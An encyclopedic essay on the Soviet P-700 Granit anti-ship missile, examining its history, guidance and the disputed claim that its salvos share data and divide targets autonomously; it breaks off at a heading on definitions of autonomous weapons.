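# The P-700 Granit anti-ship missile and the claim that it was an early autonomous weapon

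## What the Granit is and why it had to find its own targets

The P-700 Granit is a long-range anti-ship cruise missile that the Soviet navy took into service in 1983 and that Russian submarines still carry. NATO calls it the SS-N-19 Shipwreck. Its designers meant it for American aircraft carriers and their escorts, and they expected crews to fire it in a salvo, with several missiles launched close together at the same group of ships. According to a widely repeated description, the missiles in a salvo exchange data by radio and divide the enemy ships among themselves without human help. On that basis, the Granit is often described as an early autonomous weapon. Definitions of that term differ, but it roughly covers weapons that select and attack targets with no further human action after launch.

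### The missile, its makers and its dates

OKB-52, Vladimir Chelomey's design bureau in Reutov, near Moscow, designed the missile. The bureau later became NPO Mashinostroyeniya. A separate institute in Leningrad, known as NII-49 and later as TsNII Granit, developed the guidance system. The institute is now the company Granit-Electron.

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) data sheet *P-700 3M-45 Granat SS-N-19 SHIPWRECK* (2000) lists the missile as 10 metres long, 0.85 metres across and 7,000 kg in weight, with either 750 kg of high explosive or a 500-kiloton nuclear warhead. These figures are typical of reference works. A solid-fuel booster drives the missile out of its launch tube, underwater if necessary, and a jet engine, whose type is disputed, then powers the cruise. Missilery.info's *Anti-ship cruise missile P-700 Granite (3M-45)* gives a top speed of Mach 2.5 at high altitude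 and Mach 1.5 near the sea surface.

Range is less settled. FAS gives 625 km, Missilery.info gives 600 km, and other published figures go down to 400 km. Some of the spread may come from the flight path, since a jet burns more fuel per kilometre in the dense air near the surface, so a missile that flies low for longer will not get as far. But none of these figures comes with a flight profile or a test record.

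Three types of ship received the missile. According to Missilery.info, each Oscar-class submarine (Project 949A in Russian usage) carries 24, each Kirov-class nuclear cruiser carries 20, and the aircraft carrier Admiral Kuznetsov had launchers for 12. The Kursk, which sank in August 2000 with 24 Granits on board, was an Oscar-class submarine.

Efremov, who succeeded Chelomey as chief designer in 1984, dates the idea to the mid-1960s in his history *Cruise Missiles*. MilitaryRussia.Ru (2017), the weapons writer Dmitry Kornev's site, gives a more exact chronology. On 8 April 1966 the Soviet government's Military-Industrial Commission told the bureau to submit a design by early 1967. The first studies produced a missile about 13 metres long, and the solid-fuel rocket motor under consideration could not deliver the required performance. The bureau issued a new preliminary design in 1969, won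 approval for it in 1970 and began full development the same year.

The first underwater test launch took place on 26 February 1976, according to Naidenov (2015), *Первые крылатые ракеты П-5 и П-5Д*, an article by a specialist at the manufacturer's history centre. State trials began in 1979. The cruiser Kirov carried the missile from 1980, and the navy formally accepted it on 19 July 1983. Missilery.info dates the acceptance decree to 12 March 1983, but it also says the trials ended in August of that year, after both dates, so its chronology deserves little weight.

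### The operator of the P-6

The seeker, a radar in the missile's nose, finds a ship and steers the missile to it, but it works only over the last part of the flight. Before that, the Granit relies on inertial guidance. Onboard instruments measure the missile's accelerations, and a computer uses them to calculate how far it has travelled and in what direction. Inertial guidance can bring the missile to a given location, but it cannot detect whether a ship is there or which ship it is.

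On an earlier missile from the same bureau, a man on the submarine settled that question. The P-6, in service from 1964, had a range of about 250 km, and Efremov sets out how its crew used it:

1. Instruments on the submarine computed the range and bearing of the target, and the crew entered these into the missiles chosen for launch.
2. The operator followed each missile's position in flight and corrected its course by radio command.
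3. Once the missile's radar was on, its picture of the enemy formation appeared on the operator's display, and the operator chose a ship.
4. After checking that the seeker was tracking that ship steadily, the operator sent the command to descend.
5. The radio link ended there, and the missile homed on the chosen ship by itself at low altitude.

Radio at these frequencies needs a mostly clear line of sight, which is one reason the missile flew as high as it did. Naidenov gives 7,000 metres for the search phase and 100 metres for the run-in. The distance to the radio horizon in kilometres is roughly 4.1 times the square root of the height in metres, so a missile at 7,000 metres could keep contact with an antenna at sea level out to about 340 km, well beyond its own range.

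The drawback was that the submarine had to surface to fire and stay there, with its antenna turned towards the missile, until the operator had picked a target. Those minutes on the surface were dangerous for a boat within 250 km of an American carrier.

Even the P-6 did not depend wholly on its operator. Efremov mentions in passing a second mode in which the missile selected a target itself and homed on it. He does not explain how it chose the target or how often crews were supposed to use the mode. Still, a Soviet anti-ship missile could in some form select a target without an operator almost twenty years before the Granit entered service.

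### Cutting the link

Chelomey's bureau first removed the need for an operator in its short-range missiles. The Ametist, accepted into service in 1968, could be launched under water and home on a ship autonomously, but its range was only about 70 km. The Bazalt, which replaced the P-6, could fly more than 500 km but still needed a surfaced submarine and a link to an operator.

The Granit was to combine the Bazalt's range with the Ametist's underwater launch. According to MilitaryRussia.Ru, the original research task called for a missile that could be launched from the surface or from under water and would choose the main target in a formation without communicating with the ship that fired it. Underwater launch made that independence almost inevitable, because a submerged boat has no antenna in the air for receiving a radar picture. Efremov and Naidenov both call the Granit the first long-range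 missile of its kind with an autonomous guidance system.

Evgeny Khlypalo, a control theorist who worked at the guidance institute from 1952, proposed autonomous control systems with no radio-command link. Colleagues at first thought the idea absurd, but the institute later used it in several products, according to a recollection in *The development of applied theory of automatic control* (Sharov, 2021), a history of the institute's work. Sharov was Khlypalo's doctoral student and writes about him with open admiration. The passage also names no missile, so it could refer to the Ametist as easily as to the Granit. It is still good evidence that engineers regarded removing the operator as a serious step.

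One source, FAS, disagrees and lists the Granit's guidance as "inertial with command update", which would mean that somebody could send it corrections in flight. The data sheet gives no source for this. It also describes the Granit as a derivative of the Bazalt, which did have a command link, so the entry may have been carried over from the older missile. The contrary account, by two authors from the manufacturer, is stronger evidence.

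### Eleven minutes

Some arithmetic shows what the designers took on when they gave up the link. Take a range of 500 km and a speed of Mach 2.5, which in the thin, cold air at high altitude is about 740 metres per second:

500,000 m ÷ 740 m/s ≈ 676 s, or a little over 11 minutes.

A warship at 30 knots moves about 10.4 km in those 11 minutes. The firing crew can aim ahead of a ship that holds its course, but a ship that turns may be anywhere in a circle of that radius, an area of some 340 square kilometres. Any stretch flown low enlarges that area, because at Mach 1.5 the missile takes about a minute longer to cover each 100 km.

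The same sum for the older missiles, using the ranges and speeds that Naidenov and Efremov give, puts the Granit in context.

| Missile | Launch | Range | Flight time to that range | Movement of a 30-knot ship | Operator link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-6 | Surfaced | 250 km | about 10 min | 9 km | Yes |
| Ametist | Submerged | 70 km | about 3.5 min | 3 km | No |
| Bazalt | Surfaced | 500 km | about 14 min | 13 km | Yes |
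| Granit | Submerged or from a surface ship | 500 km | about 11 min | 10 km | No |

The P-6's target had nearly as much time to move as the Granit's, but an operator could look at the radar picture and correct for the movement. The Ametist had no operator, though its target did not have time to move far.

All this assumes that the crew knew where the target was when they fired, and usually they did not. Someone had to detect the ships and get a report to the submarine, whose crew then had to prepare the missiles. If this took half an hour, to take an illustrative figure, the ships would have had 41 minutes to move instead of 11, and the circle would have grown to a radius of 38 km and an area of about 4,600 square kilometres.

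After finding ships in that circle, the missile still had to pick the right one. A carrier sails with escorts, so a missile that homed in on the first radar echo it detected might well hit a destroyer instead. MilitaryRussia.Ru reports that, to pick out the largest ship, the Granit's guidance program compared the sizes of the echoes and their distances from the target's expected position.

### Where the target reports came from

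Target designation means the position and type of the target, supplied to the launching ship or submarine before it fires. At 500 km the target is far below the horizon of the ship's own radar, so the Soviet navy relied on aircraft and satellites. The airborne system, called Uspekh, used Ka-25 helicopters and the Tu-95RTs, a long-range reconnaissance version of the Tu-95 bomber. Either aircraft, when close enough to track a carrier group by radar, was within reach of the carrier's fighters.

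The Legenda satellite system was supposed to solve this. Efremov writes that only spacecraft could supply target data for such long-range missiles, and that Chelomey's bureau began work on the system, with the mathematician Mstislav Keldysh helping to work out the orbits. It had two kinds of satellite. The US-P picked up ships' radio and radar emissions. The US-A carried its own radar and had to fly low, because a radar echo weakens with the fourth power of the distance to the target, so doubling the distance leaves a sixteenth of the signal. At that height, large solar panels would have caused enough drag to bring the satellite down quickly, so most US-A satellites drew their power from a small nuclear reactor.

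Legenda could send its data directly to the ships and submarines or to stations on land. A satellite in low orbit passes over a given stretch of sea in minutes, so the system could not watch one place continuously. Between passes, its reports became outdated and the circle in the calculation above grew.

### What people decided before launch

A human commander decided to attack and chose which group of ships to attack and when. The crew entered the target's expected position and, according to MilitaryRussia.Ru, its type. They also chose how many missiles to fire, up to the full load. Missilery.info distinguishes an attack on a single ship from a group attack on a formation, which implies that the crew chose between them before firing, but it does not describe how. Efremov gives the full sequence of operator actions for the P-6 but nothing comparable for the Granit, so it is harder to reconstruct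 which tasks the Granit's crew performed and which the missile did.

After launch, the crew had no link to the missile, so they could not redirect it or call it back, even if the next report showed that the ships in the area were not the intended targets.

### The Granit today

In 2015 Naidenov listed the Project 949A submarines, the Kirov-class cruiser Pyotr Veliky and the aircraft carrier Admiral Kuznetsov as armed with the Granit. The Kuznetsov's inclusion is doubtful, since unconfirmed reports say the navy removed its Granits as early as 2000 to make room for aircraft. Russia plans to replace the Granit launchers on all three types of ship with cells for the smaller Oniks and Kalibr missiles, which fit in greater numbers. The Legenda satellite system no longer works, and its successor, Liana, had four operational satellites in July 2021.

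Missilery.info thought the submarines carrying the Granit would remain an effective force until 2020, but in August 2026 the Pacific Fleet announced a firing near the southern Kuril Islands, which Japan claims. Zvezda's *Группировка ТОФ провела учебные стрельбы у Курильских островов* (2026), a report by the defence ministry's television channel, says that the submarine Omsk fired a salvo of Granits at a group of targets more than 300 km away, while the cruiser Varyag fired two Vulkan missiles and a coastal battery fired an Oniks. Lenta.ru's *Корабли ТОФ отстрелялись «Вулканами» и «Гранитами»* (2026) reports that the Omsk fired from under water. Xinhua's *Russia holds missile drills near disputed islands* (2026) notes that Russia did not say when the drill took place, and reports an objection from Japan's foreign minister.

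No outside source has confirmed the ministry's claim that every target was hit. According to the ministry, naval aircraft sent target designation to the strike group's command post, much as Soviet aircraft would have done forty years earlier, and the fleet had closed the area to civilian ships and aircraft beforehand. Zvezda does not say how many Granits were in the salvo or how the missiles selected their targets.

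## The case that the missiles shared data and divided the targets

Two writers, Herbert Efremov and Dmitry Kornev, describe a Granit salvo in detail from launch to impact. Efremov ran the design bureau from 1984, but some of the wording in the article under his name also appears in anonymous texts. Kornev, of MilitaryRussia.Ru, is an outsider who gives more technical detail, but his only stated source is another article on his own site. Both write that the missiles exchange data by radio and divide the targets among themselves without help from the crew. They differ on how this works, mainly on whether one missile leads the others.

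### Efremov's lead missile

According to Efremov, the missiles fly in formation. The lead missile flies high and searches for the ships, while the others stay at medium altitude, where enemy radar is less able to detect them. The lead missile designates targets for the others over a data link that connects them all. If the defenders shoot it down, another missile, "chosen at random", takes its place.

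He does not explain how the random choice works. The missiles would need a rule to make just one of them climb, because if two climbed at once both would be exposed, and if none did the salvo would have no view of the targets. Each missile could, for example, wait a random number of seconds after the leader's signal stopped, and the first to climb could alert the others by radio.

Later in the article, Efremov writes that the leader climbs only in short pop-ups, which make it harder to intercept. This differs slightly from flying high throughout, though a leader could cruise with the others and climb whenever it needed to scan for targets again.

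The onboard computer stores the types of enemy ships and their usual formations. The missiles compare these with what the radar detects to identify groups of ships and rank the targets. They attack the highest-ranked ship first, and once it is destroyed, the remaining missiles attack the next.

Efremov also writes that the Bazalt used the same kind of formation. The Bazalt still had a radio link to an operator, so if he is right, the use of a lead missile predates the Granit's autonomy. It could have begun as a way to give an operator one good radar picture for a whole salvo, and the Granit's designers could later have automated what the operator did with that picture.

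Two reference sites describe much the same scheme. Missilery.info calls the leader a "gunner" and says the others fly low instead of at medium altitude. It says that once the main target is destroyed, the remaining missiles each attack a different ship. Valka.cz's *P-700 Granit, SS-N-19 Shipwreck, 3M45* describes the formation with a leader as a special mode and one missile per target as the usual tactic.

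### Why one missile would fly high

The Earth's curvature limits how far a radar can see, just as it limited the P-6's radio link. For a missile at height h₁ and a ship whose upper parts stand at height h₂, the greatest distance at which the radar has a line of sight is roughly

d ≈ 4.12 (√h₁ + √h₂)

with d in kilometres and the heights in metres. The formula adds together the two distances to the horizon, and the factor 4.12 comes from the Earth's radius, increased by a third because the atmosphere bends radio waves slightly downwards.

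For a missile at 25 metres and a ship 25 metres high, this gives 4.12 × (5 + 5), or about 41 km. At 10,000 metres, the missile's horizon is 4.12 × (100 + 5), or about 430 km. Even a brief climb to 1,000 metres extends it to about 150 km. These figures are upper limits, since the seeker might not be powerful enough to detect a ship that far away, and neither Efremov nor Kornev gives its detection range.

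The difference matters most when the target designation is old. After the half-hour delay in the earlier example, the ships could be anywhere within about 38 km of their reported position. A missile flying at 25 metres would see only a little past the centre of this circle from its near edge. At 10,000 metres, it could see the whole circle from hundreds of kilometres away.

A missile that flies high can detect ships from farther away, but the ships' radars can detect it from just as far. At 10,000 metres and Mach 2.5, a missile takes almost ten minutes to cover 430 km, which gives the defenders plenty of time to shoot at it. At 25 metres and Mach 1.5, it covers the last 41 km in about 80 seconds. With a data link, one missile can fly high and send target data to the others while they stay low and out of sight, so only the high missile is exposed for almost ten minutes.

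The leader could also relay data between the other missiles. If a submarine fired one missile every five seconds, an interval chosen only for illustration, a salvo of 24 at Mach 2.5 would stretch over about 85 km. Two missiles flying at an altitude of 25 metres lose their line of sight beyond about 41 km, so the first and last could not exchange data directly, but a missile high above them could be in sight of both.

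This shows that a leader missile makes engineering sense and that designers with a working data link would have had good reason to want one, but it doesn't prove that the Granit had one.

### Kornev's version

MilitaryRussia.Ru calls the inter-missile data link SOIR and gives it several communication channels. In outline, a group attack goes like this:

1. The crew enters the type of target before launch.
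2. As the salvo approaches, radar in the missiles detects the ships.
3. The missiles exchange radar data over SOIR, and their programs assign ships to missiles according to the target type that the crew entered.
4. Each missile works out the position and movement of its assigned ship, then descends to low altitude with its radar off.
5. It flies to the point where it expects the ship to be, and near that point it switches the radar on again and locks on.
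6. The missiles follow separate paths and adjust their speed, so that several can reach a well-defended ship at the same moment from different directions.

Turning off the radar removes a signal that the ships could detect, and flying low keeps the missile below their horizon, but the missile cannot track its target until the radar comes back on. If it descends 100 km away and flies on at Mach 1.5, it takes a little over three minutes to arrive, and a ship at 30 knots moves about 3 km in that time. The missile has already measured the ship's movement, so its predicted position for the ship should be off by less than 3 km unless the ship turns. When the radar comes back on, the missile would have a fair chance of finding its assigned ship rather than a neighbouring one, provided the ships were several kilometres apart.

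Kornev doesn't mention a lead missile or say how many missiles take the first look. If they all do, they must all fly high enough to see the ships, which exposes the whole salvo for a time but means it doesn't depend on any one missile to see them. If only one does, it does the same job as Efremov's leader. The two accounts could describe one procedure, two modes of the same weapon, or two stages in its design, and we can't tell which from either account.

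Dividing the targets would have mattered because of the size of the salvos. According to MilitaryRussia.Ru, the planners wanted salvos of at least 20 missiles to overwhelm a carrier group whose F-14 fighters carried long-range Phoenix missiles. If all 20 applied the same selection rule to the same ships, they would tend to pick the same target, so some missiles would be wasted and the escorts would escape.

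### Finding the carrier among the echoes

An invented example shows why the selection rule that Kornev reports would need both the size of an echo and its distance from the expected point. Suppose the radar detects three ships:

- a destroyer 2 km from the expected point, with a medium-sized echo
- an aircraft carrier 7 km away, with a large echo
- an oil tanker 45 km away, also with a large echo

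A rule based only on distance would pick the destroyer, and one based only on size might pick the tanker. A rule that combined them could pick the carrier, since the tanker is too far away to be the ship in the original report. Kornev does not explain how the program weighed size against distance, and the weighting would have depended on how old the report was. The rule would also fail if a tanker were close to the carrier, unless the missile had some other way to tell them apart.

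The stored ship types and formations may have been that other way. Missilery.info says the data on formations let a missile distinguish a convoy from a carrier group or a landing force and attack the main ships in it. Presumably the program compared the pattern of echoes with the stored layouts, so that a large ship ringed by smaller ones would match a carrier with its escorts. Kornev is more cautious than the other writers and reports only that people said the missile stored images of ships and groups.

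The sources also disagree about the computers that ran these programs. Efremov, Missilery.info and Valka.cz all describe one computer with three processors, while MilitaryRussia.Ru describes four computers. In its account, the first two ran the same program in parallel and the third compared their results. A mismatch showed that one of the two was wrong but not which, so the system then ran a test and switched off the faulty one. Adding a fourth computer made it possible to test the other three in rotation.

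The three processors could be these three working computers, in which case the disagreement is only about how to count. Either way, the redundancy guards against a breakdown inside a single missile, so it would be just as useful in a missile that never exchanged data with another.

### Game theory

Kornev writes that the guidance institute used game theory to create several algorithms for distributing targets among the missiles. Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. It suits this problem because the best way to divide missiles among ships depends on how the defenders divide their weapons among the missiles.

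Take a very simple case. An attacker must send a whole salvo against either a carrier, worth 3 points, or an escort, worth 1. The defender can protect only one of the two, and the protection always works. An attacker who always goes for the carrier scores nothing, because the defender will learn to protect it every time. The best plan is to choose at random, with a one-in-four chance of attacking the carrier and a three-in-four chance of attacking the escort. This scores an average of 0.75 points whatever the defender does:

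- if the defender protects the carrier, ¾ × 1 = 0.75
- if the defender protects the escort, ¼ × 3 = 0.75

Real attacks are more complicated, and nobody has published the institute's algorithms. But the example shows that game theory can lead to a different choice of target than Efremov's fixed order, in which the missiles always attack the most important ship first. The difference may be smaller in practice, because several missiles can attack the carrier while others attack the escorts.

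The claim is also easier to believe because engineers could have worked through the games in Leningrad and loaded only the resulting rules into the missile. The onboard computer would then look up or calculate target assignments from the number and type of ships, which takes much less computation than solving a game in flight.

### The two accounts side by side

| | Efremov | MilitaryRussia.Ru |
|---|---|---|
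| Lead missile | One flies high or climbs in short pop-ups | None mentioned |
| Choice of successor | At random | None mentioned |
| Other missiles | Fly at medium altitude | Descend to low altitude with radar off |
| Computers | One, with three processors | Four |
| Fixed before launch | Stored ship types and formations | Target type, expected position and distribution algorithms |
| Attack | Most important ship first, then the next | Order depends on the plan of attack; several missiles can strike one ship at once |

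Both accounts include data exchange between missiles and automatic target selection, so these parts of the claim have the broadest support. Only Efremov mentions the random successor, and only Kornev mentions game theory.

### Testimony from the guidance institute

The best evidence is a single sentence by Sharov, the control engineer whose history of the guidance institute also describes Khlypalo's early proposals. His list of the institute's achievements includes a system for controlling a salvo of missiles that hits targets selectively, "autonomously, without the participation of an operator". He says the Granit, the Vulkan and the Oniks have this system.

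Sharov was already working for the institute in the 1960s, so he was well placed to know. He also lists salvo control as an achievement separate from the Granit's flight control, which suggests more than a group of missiles that each had a good seeker. But he does not mention a data link, a lead missile or an exchange of radar data, and his sentence would also fit a simpler system. Before launch, the ship's computer could assign the largest echo to one missile, the second largest to another, and so on. The missiles would then divide the targets without radio contact, but if the defenders shot down the one meant for the carrier, no other would take over its task.

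A later article, *Artificial Intelligence Methods in Control Systems Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2022), by Sharov, Smirnov and Tolmachev, gives some idea of how the company divides the work between ship and missile. It describes three linked parts. The first gathers the number, positions and types of the targets. The second, on board the ship, uses this information and the combat task to prepare flight instructions for a group launch. The third, in the missile, guides it to its assigned target. Sharov and colleagues also want next-generation weapons to make wider use of salvo fire, to resist jamming and locate targets more accurately. "Wider use" implies that existing missiles already gain something from flying together. However, the article is about the company's systems in general, and its description is consistent with the ship doing much of the target distribution.

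Sharov covers the institute's work on nonlinear, optimal and self-adjusting control systems at some length but never mentions game theory. This is only weak evidence against Kornev's claim about it, because Sharov's subject is how to keep a missile stable and on course, which is a different problem from dividing up targets. He credits Alexander Barabanov, who worked at the institute from 1955 to 1980, with laying the foundations of the Granit's digital autopilot and homing system, but does not say who wrote the target-distribution algorithms.

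According to Valka.cz, a missile fired from a surface ship sends a radar image of the target area back to the ship by data link, though submarines do not use this link. The site lists several reference books but does not tie this detail to any of them. If it is correct, a cruiser's crew could perhaps watch the attack and would not be entirely cut off from the salvo, but the site does not describe any way for them to change the missiles' targets.

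No officer who fired Granits seems to have published a description of the missiles exchanging data or dividing the targets. A submarine crew would not have seen this happen, because they had no link to the missiles after launch. They would have had to learn the results from observers or recordings at the test range. But they would know which settings they entered before firing, and whether one of those settings was for dividing the targets among the missiles.

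## The case for doubt

Efremov is the only designer who describes the lead missile, and he may not have written that description. The English article under his name shares long stretches of wording with an entry in a volunteer-edited online encyclopedia. Fandom's *P-700 Granit* preserves an older version of that entry. Both texts say the Granit replaced two missiles that were effective "but with too short a range". Both mention a "unique guidance mode" for missiles fired in a swarm, a leader that climbs "in short pop-ups", and "battle formations pre-programmed" in the onboard computer. So many shared phrases mean that one text borrowed from the other or both borrowed from a third.

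### Who copied whom

The page with Efremov's article has no date and doesn't refer to a Russian original, so it is hard to say which text came first. Its English is rougher, with "the missiles left are attacking next prioritized target" where Fandom has a normal sentence. Editors tend to polish what they borrow, which suggests that the Efremov text is older. But the encyclopedia entry does not cite Efremov. For the salvo, it cites a Russian missile site and VectorSite, a website by Greg Goebel, who was describing a lead missile for the older Bazalt by March 2007.

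A better clue is that the article explains the salvo twice, in neighbouring paragraphs, with different details. The first explanation includes the medium altitude and the randomly chosen successor, and the second includes the pop-ups. Just before the first, the article calls the missile the largest cruise missile "in use by any military force" and gives its range as 625 km, which is the figure in the American FAS data sheet. The head of the design bureau would have had little reason to describe his own missile twice, or to write like a foreign reference book. The most likely explanation seems to be that a translator or web editor padded out a shorter Russian article with material from English websites, though only the Russian original could prove it.

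If it is right, the details about the lead missile and its random successor can't be attributed to the designer, and they rest on reference sites that cite no source. The broader claim would still have support, because Sharov's sentence about salvo control has nothing in common with the shared passage. Kornev is unlikely to have taken his account from that passage either, since he describes a data link but no leader.

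The encyclopedia's editors have become more cautious. The version on Fandom presents the salvo mode as fact, while the current one begins "It is widely claimed", carries a warning about the article's accuracy and adds that the description has met with some doubt. It cites only the May 2012 issue of *Naval and Merchant Ships*, a Chinese magazine, for that doubt, and gives no author, title or argument. No Russian or Western specialist seems to have published a detailed rebuttal, so the sceptical case consists mostly of gaps in the evidence.

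### An American assessment from Russian material

The story has spread so widely that it looks better supported than it is. www1.ru's *The P-700 Granit, aircraft carrier killer, guaranteed a strategic advantage* (2024) states as fact that the missiles line up in a dense formation and exchange information about which targets they are attacking.

In June 2026 the American website 19FortyFive published *Russia Built a 24,000-Ton Submarine for One Job*, which describes the Oscar class as designed to overwhelm a carrier's defences "in a single coordinated salvo". On 22 June several Russian outlets reported the article as news from the United States. Lenta.ru's *В США рассказали о советском «Граните» для уничтожения авианосцев* (2026) quoted its description of missiles that exchange target information while some of them fly high to search. The headline on the state broadcaster's site, Vesti.ru's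 *В США оценили способность советских ракет "Гранит" уничтожать авианосцы* (2026), went further, saying that people in the US had "assessed" the missiles' ability to destroy carriers. Life.ru's *«Умный залп» из прошлого* (2026) promised to explain why the missile's logic had impressed the Americans.

Vesti.ru also says that the missiles distribute tasks among themselves, which is not in the passage that Lenta.ru quotes. Both outlets give the nuclear warhead a yield of up to 50 kilotons, a tenth of the FAS figure, without mentioning the difference. Neither cites any source except the American article. A Russian reader could easily think that American analysts had confirmed the claim, when a website had only retold a story that Russian sites had carried for well over a decade.

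The story may still be true, but ten articles repeating it provide no more evidence than the one or two they came from.

### Turbojet or ramjet

For many years outsiders could not agree on whether the missile had a turbojet or a ramjet. A turbojet compresses incoming air with a spinning compressor and can run at low speed. A ramjet relies on its forward speed alone to compress the air, so a booster must first bring the missile to high speed. The two engines differ in weight, fuel consumption and the booster they need, so an analyst who does not know which one a missile has can only guess at its range.

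Western reference works mostly described the engine as a turbojet, but they disagreed even about the missile's outward appearance. Military Periscope's *SS-N-19 Shipwreck anti-ship missile* describes an air intake under the body and two small boosters, while Fandom describes a ring-shaped intake in the nose and a single booster at the back. Military Periscope also says the Granit evolved from the P-6 and Bazalt family, which has its intake underneath, so its description may have been an extrapolation from those older missiles.

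Some of the apparent agreement also came from copying. GulfLINK's *Russian Anti-Ship Missile Designations*, a table on a US Defense Department website, calls the missile the "Granat" and describes it as a more successful "turbojet alternative" to the Bazalt. FAS gets the name wrong in the same way and uses almost the same description. Two analysts are unlikely to have come up with that phrase separately, because it makes little sense when the Bazalt also has a turbojet. The table's place on a government website doesn't make it stronger evidence, because it is a list of names, not an intelligence assessment.

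On 10 September 2001 Jane's, the British defence publisher, published Richard Scott's article "Russia's 'Shipwreck' missile enigma solved". Later accounts cite it, along with Ronald Fry's 2004 history of ramjet propulsion, as evidence that the engine is a ramjet. But Efremov's article says that the designers compared several options and chose a turbojet, and that they were the first to solve the problem of starting it very quickly as the missile left the water. This passage is more likely to be his than the description of the salvo, because it concerns the bureau's own engineering work and does not appear in the encyclopedia entry. The missile's nose intake does not prove that the engine is a ramjet, since the MiG-21 fighter also had one and used a turbojet. On balance, the evidence for a turbojet is stronger.

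The dispute over the engine matters for the data link because an engine is much easier to study from outside than a computer program. Its intake is visible in photographs, and sensors can measure the heat of its exhaust. If Western writers were still arguing about the engine 18 years after the missile entered service, they can't have known much about how its software chose targets. Their descriptions of the salvo therefore deserve little weight. The Russian engineers knew what they had built, so this objection does not apply to their accounts.

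Western intelligence services may have known more than appears in the reference books. The US Navy had good reason to record radio signals during Soviet missile trials, and signals between missiles in flight would be the best evidence an outsider could get. No declassified American assessment seems to confirm or reject the claim that the missiles exchanged data.

### The missiles in the Kursk

The Russian navy worried that NATO would try to recover one of the Granits that went down with the Kursk, and it guarded the wreck until salvage crews had raised the submarine. The crews recovered the missiles intact, and Russia kept them.

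An engineer who took one of those missiles apart could have determined whether it had the transmitter, receiver and antennas needed for an inter-missile data link. The rules for dividing targets would be harder to find, because they would be in the computer's memory. But Russia does not seem to have published anything about the guidance equipment. The Jane's article cannot have drawn on an inspection of the recovered missiles, since it appeared a month before the wreck reached harbour.

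The navy's anxiety shows that it thought the missile held secrets worth protecting. A seeker, a jammer or a nuclear weapon's safety devices would have been enough to cause that anxiety, so it is not evidence of a data link in particular.

### What the navy has fired

Several Granit firings are public, but the reports give very little of what would be needed to test the claim.

| Firing | Granits fired | Target | Reported result |
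|---|---|---|---|
| Submarine Smolensk, Barents Sea, apparently July 2017 | 1 | One sea target, about 400 km away | Success |
| Pacific Fleet exercise, August 2018 | Not stated | Two surface targets, also attacked by three other missile types | Seven hits by all types together |
| Submarine Omsk, August 2026 | A salvo of unstated size | A group of targets | All targets hit, according to the ministry |

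C4Defence's *granit trial by russian sub* covers a launch by the submarine Smolensk, and TWZ's *Watch Russia’s Only Operational Battlecruiser Launch A Massive “Shipwreck” Anti-Ship Missile* covers one by the cruiser Pyotr Veliky. Each launch involved a single missile, which had no other missile to share data with.

CSIS's *Russian Navy Tests Antiship Missiles* (2018), a summary by an American think tank, reports that in a 2018 exercise the fleet fired Vulkan, Granit, Malakhit and Oniks missiles at two surface targets and scored seven hits. The submarine Tomsk, the cruiser Varyag and two corvettes took part. The summary does not say how many missiles were fired, how many of them were Granits, or how many hits each target took. The Russian news agency TASS put the targets 250 to 500 km away, which cannot be true for every missile, because the Malakhit's range is usually given as about 120 km.

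Even a full breakdown of hits by target would have revealed little about whether the missiles coordinated. The ships fired from the Sea of Okhotsk and from the coast of Kamchatka, and their crews could have agreed beforehand who would attack which target. If four missiles had hit one target and three the other, such planning would explain the split as well as communication between the missiles would. Exercises of this kind test whether missiles of different types work and whether crews can fire them on schedule. An observer would need the flight recordings to learn anything about how the targets were distributed among the missiles.

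The Omsk's salvo comes closest to the evidence needed because it involved several missiles of one type and more than one target, but the ministry has not published which missile hit which target.

If a proper test took place, it was most likely during the Soviet state trials. Missilery.info describes trials from shore stands and from the first ships to carry the missile, and four years would have left plenty of time to fire salvos at groups of target ships. How many missiles the largest salvo contained is not public. When the Kursk sank, MarineLink wrote that submarines of its class launched Granits in salvos of one to 24, but this describes what the submarines could do, not a test result.

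No combat use of the Granit is known. The National Interest writes that the Oscar class has never fought, and National Security Journal found no case of an Oscar-class submarine firing in combat. Any observations of a Granit salvo would therefore come from tests rather than from an attack on a real formation that was shooting back.

### Eight missiles and one carrier

Even if someone saw every missile in a salvo turn towards the aircraft carrier, the apparent coordination need not be real, as a simple invented example shows.

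Suppose a submarine fires eight missiles at a carrier and three escorts, all within 15 km of the ships' expected position. The carrier's radar echo has a strength of 100, in arbitrary units, and the escorts' echoes have strengths of 30, 25 and 20. Each missile's only rule is to attack the largest echo within 15 km of the expected position. All eight therefore attack the carrier without sending or receiving any messages.

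Suppose the planners want five missiles to attack the carrier and one to attack each escort. The crew could fix this division before launch by setting five missiles to attack the largest echo and one to attack each of the next three largest. Or the missiles could work out the same division by radio in flight.

| Method | Missiles sent at the carrier | Missiles sent at each escort | Data link needed |
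|---|---|---|---|
| Same rule in every missile | 8 | 0 | No |
| Division fixed before launch | 5 | 1 | No |
| Division agreed in flight | 5 | 1 | Yes |

A spread of hits would rule out the first method only if the seekers never picked the wrong ship. They sometimes would, because the strength of a ship's echo changes with the radar's viewing angle. If each of the eight missiles had a one-in-ten chance of picking the wrong ship, the chance of at least one error would be 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57%, so a stray hit on an escort would be weak evidence against the first method.

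A neat spread of missiles across the targets, repeated over several trials, would show that somebody or something had divided the targets, but not when. To find out, the testers would have to remove some missiles in flight. If the defenders shot down four of the five missiles meant for the carrier, a fixed division would leave one missile heading for the carrier and three for the escorts. With a working data link, the surviving missiles could detect the losses and redirect two or three of those meant for the escorts to the carrier. No published account of a firing includes a change of target after a loss, which is the result that would really support the claim.

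Against strong defences, the crude rule of sending all eight missiles at the carrier might well work better than dividing them. If the defenders stop seven missiles out of every eight, a salvo aimed entirely at the carrier hits it once on average, while the five-and-three division hits it only about 0.6 times. This weakens the argument that the designers must have wanted a data link because sending all eight missiles at the carrier would be wasteful.

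Sharov's testimony is a more serious obstacle for the sceptic. He would hardly have listed eight missiles obeying the same simple rule among the institute's achievements, though he might have listed a way of dividing the targets before launch. Efremov's bureau may already have used one in the Bazalt, since Goebel writes that half of each salvo was programmed to attack the carrier while the rest divided up the other ships. Dividing the targets before launch would fit Sharov's words and need no radio, but it would not explain SOIR, the data link that Kornev describes. A maintenance manual or a labelled piece of hardware could show whether Kornev is right.

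## Whether it was an autonomous weapon, and under whose control

A manual proving that Granit missiles exchanged data would settle the argument about SOIR, but not whether the Granit was an autonomous weapon, because people define that term differently. Under the definitions that governments and the Red Cross use, the data link makes almost no difference, and the answer depends much more on what the crew knew about the ships they were firing at.

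### Three definitions

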